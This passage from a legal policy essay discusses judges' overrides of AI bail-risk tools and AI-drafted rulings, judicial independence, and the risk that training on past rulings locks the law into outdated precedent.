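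Limits on individual judges are harder to justify, even though differences in skill seem to be real and lasting. Suppose 62 judges each have 40 checkable overrides, and each judge is right half the time in the long run. By luck alone, about one of them will have a record that looks significantly worse than chance. A court could review a judge's files because of a bad record, but it would need several years of data before restricting the judge's powers.

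Near-binding recommendations raise questions about judicial independence. In *C.W.*, the Superior Court of New Jersey, Appellate Division refused to treat a recommendation to detain as a presumption that the defendant must overcome. A judge may, but need not, accept it as sufficient initial evidence. The Superior Tribunal de Justicia del Chubut stressed that judges must be free from improper interference, including by other members of the judiciary. A court manager who gives judges lower ratings for disagreeing with a supplier's score puts pressure on decisions in individual cases, with much less authority to do so than a legislature has to narrow judges' discretion. The legislature acts openly, through a general law that voters can change.

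Judicial independence exists to protect litigants, and a judge's habit of double-counting old convictions doesn't protect anyone. For bail, the best compromise seems to be a rule that makes it easier to override the AI to release someone than to detain them. A judge could release someone against the AI's advice with a short written reason, but detaining someone against its advice would require a specific fact and a second judge's review within a day. The second judge should decide before seeing the first judge's conclusion, or the review may become a formality. For AI drafts in hard cases, courts should require only reasons, because there is no reliable outcome on which to score the judge.

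### Technological–legal lock-in

Crootof's main worry about "cyborg justice" was its long-term effect on law. The common law changes when one judge distinguishes an old precedent, other judges adopt the distinction, and the exception eventually becomes the rule. A system trained on past rulings tends to recommend what past judges did. If judges always follow it, they stop departing from precedent, and the next version of the system is trained on rulings that the previous version shaped. Crootof calls this "technological–legal lock-in". She expected bureaucratic inertia, lobbying and the cost of replacing software to make it worse, partly because few people notice a rule once it is part of a program.

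She doubted that the power to override would solve the problem. Courts tend to reserve overrides for unusual cases, but when society changes its mind about a rule, the rule produces unfair results in ordinary cases. Her example was American sentencing for cocaine, which depended heavily on whether the drug was crack or powder. A judge who objected to that difference would have objected in case after case. Auditors who treat frequent overrides as a warning sign would single out the judges who noticed the problem first.

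Crootof wanted courts to require regular retraining and budget for it, and Volokh had suggested replacing AI judges every three years. Updates are much easier now that suppliers release new language models several times a year and a system with a search function can use a ruling soon after it is published. Outdated knowledge is therefore a smaller problem than it was in 2019.

Retraining a model on new rulings can't recover the departures judges would have made without its drafts. Suppose judges working alone would depart from an old rule in 10 cases out of 100, but do so in only 2 when they start from a confidently worded draft. Then 98 per cent of the rulings used for retraining will follow the old rule instead of 90 per cent, whether the model is retrained every week or every three years.

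A language model also learns from scholarship, news and foreign law, so it can help a judge argue that a rule is out of date, which could speed up legal change. But updating the model can also change the law in practice without anybody deciding that it should. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 gave nearly opposite advice about breaking contracts, so a court that switched suppliers might see its draft rulings change direction with no new precedent for anyone to appeal. Before adopting a new version, a court should run it on a fixed set of past cases and have judges examine every changed result.

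Risk tools can get locked into outdated estimates in a different way, because they learn from defendants' behaviour rather than from rulings. If judges detained everyone with the top score, the court would never find out whether such defendants had become safer to release, perhaps because of a new reminder service. The mid-Atlantic researchers could estimate the risk of these defendants directly only because judges had released many of them against the tool's advice.

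Lock-in is sometimes desirable. Crootof compares it to Odysseus having himself tied to the mast. A society might want to fix a rule in favour of release so that judges can't abandon it after one frightening crime. She objects that private suppliers often choose what to lock in, and that even an elected legislature would be binding its successors.

Judges override risk tools so often that they are unlikely to lock in the tools' recommendations through deference any time soon. Lock-in is more likely with AI-drafted rulings, because accepting a draft saves hours and a judge's edits can leave no record of disagreement. Disclosing which drafts judges signed unchanged would help, because developers could then exclude those rulings from the training data.
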